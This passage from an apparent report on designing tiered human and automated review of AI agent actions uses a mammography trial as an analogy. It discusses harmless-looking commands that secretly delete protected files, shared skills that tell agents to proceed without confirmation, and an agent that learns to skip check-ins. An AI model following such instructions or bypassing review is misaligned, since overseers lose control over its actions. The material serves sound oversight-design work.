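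The group with AI support had 6.4 detected cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and radiologists had 44 per cent less to read, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Sorting could still be unsafe, because single reading might have missed some dangerous cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) therefore reports cancers found after screening had missed them. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its target of ruling out an increase of 20 per cent or more.

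Screening with AI support found 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent for standard screening, and both correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women. The software also helped radiologists spot cancers, so the trial does not show how much of the improvement came from sorting.

In the MASAI trial, software did not clear anyone on its own. In Norwegian screening data, the software version used in the trial gave its top score to only 87.1 per cent of the cancers that screening had found. If nobody had read the lower-scoring examinations, about one in eight of those cancers would have been missed.

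The trial also shifted effort from easy cases to hard ones among specialists who already caught about three-quarters of cancers. A company whose approver catches 13.6 per cent of dangerous requests has a different problem, and giving that person fewer requests may not solve it.

### Reviewers with the same blind spot

An automated reviewer may miss the same dangers as the agent, especially if both run on similar models. Hiding the agent's explanations from the reviewer prevents one kind of shared error, but it does not give the reviewer any facts the agent lacked.

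*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a common command that clears old files from a software project and rebuilds it. What the command deletes depends on a separate file, so it removes temporary files in one project and the source code in another. A human or machine reviewer who reads only the command can't tell which it will delete.

They tested this with 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. Without any approval, 71.6 per cent of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 62.7 per cent under auto mode running on a substitute classifier model. Their system, Caper, runs the command in an isolated copy of the project, then shows a reviewing model what changed. With Caper, 7.8 per cent of the tasks ended in harm, and it blocked only 1.0 per cent of otherwise identical tasks with a harmless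 tool.

Asking the model to predict the command's effects without running it reduced harm to 3.9 per cent but blocked 61.8 per cent of the harmless versions, so the reviewer needed to see what the command did. Caper cannot undo anything that leaves its isolated copy, such as a payment, and a malicious program might run harmlessly there and cause damage later.

Human reviewers can also miss the same dangerous requests that the software misses. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused 137 of the 937 dangerous commands that auto mode blocked, or 15 per cent, but only 6 of the 116 that it let through, or 5 per cent. If they had reviewed everything auto mode let through, the share of dangerous commands caught would have risen from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. In the worked example, that review would take almost 30 hours a week and stop one more dangerous request about every four months.

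The tiers may also depend on each other by design. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes an AI laboratory where an AI reviewer screens code changes first and human reviewers act on its output. If the AI reviewer misses a problem, the human reviewers may have no reason to look for it.

### The cases left for people

The lower tiers settle the easy requests, so the few that reach the approver are difficult. An approver who gets 14 a week can spend half an hour on each, for a total of seven hours instead of the 30 it takes to review everything. That leaves time to phone a supplier or consult an engineer, which could raise the catch rate more than reading the same prompt more slowly.

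The approver also loses practice. Someone who sees three strange requests a day may no longer know what an ordinary one looks like, the problem Bainbridge described in automated plants. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that naming someone in an escalation table does not preserve their skill. The company could give the approver a few ordinary and planted requests each week, though this uses up some of the time that delegation saved.

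Dangerous requests that the software passes are harder to deal with, because nobody sees them. In the example, there would be about one a week among almost 1,200 passed requests. If the company checked 100 of these at random each week, even a perfect checker would find a miss only about once every 11 weeks. Planting dangerous requests shows much sooner whether the software misses them, but only for the kinds somebody thought to plant.

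### Who sets the thresholds

The company using an agent may not be the one that decides what runs without review. Many agents load "skills", which are shared packages of instructions for particular tasks. Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, analysed 1.53 million skills and estimated that about one in 17 contains instructions to reduce human oversight, for example by proceeding without confirmation. In a sample they checked by hand, 70.1 per cent of such instructions applied unconditionally. Most of the writers probably wanted the task to run smoothly. Because skills spread by copying, an instruction that one person wrote for convenience can take effect at many companies that never discussed it.

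An instruction of this kind can remove a checkpoint that exists only because of another instruction, but it has less effect on a gate that separate software enforces. For instance, Claude Code ignores a project's settings file if the file tries to turn on auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Thresholds can also loosen through use. *Hedwig* (2026) presents a coding agent that learns from the user's past decisions how often to check in. When a simulated user approved 95 per cent of requests, the agent began to skip the check-in before carrying out low-risk plans. Security-sensitive files still triggered a check-in, whatever the user's habits. That exception is important because a tired approver can have the same approval rate as a satisfied one, so software that learns from approval rates may reduce oversight where it is already weakest.

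The people who delegate most may also be the least suited to setting the limits. Wu and colleagues surveyed developers and found that those who gave agents more autonomy in planning, software architecture and security also approved all seven types of action without close review more often. The researchers found no sign that these developers compensated with other safeguards.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends naming the person or role that owns each consequential decision. It also recommends comparing human and automated verdicts separately for each risk level and each version of the automated reviewer. A single average could hide that a reviewer does well on file changes but badly on payments, and an update could change its performance on either.

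The approver should probably not set the threshold alone, since raising it reduces their own workload, and neither should colleagues who want their requests approved quickly. The company could send any rule change to the top tier, because one mistaken "allow" rule can let through every later action of the same kind.
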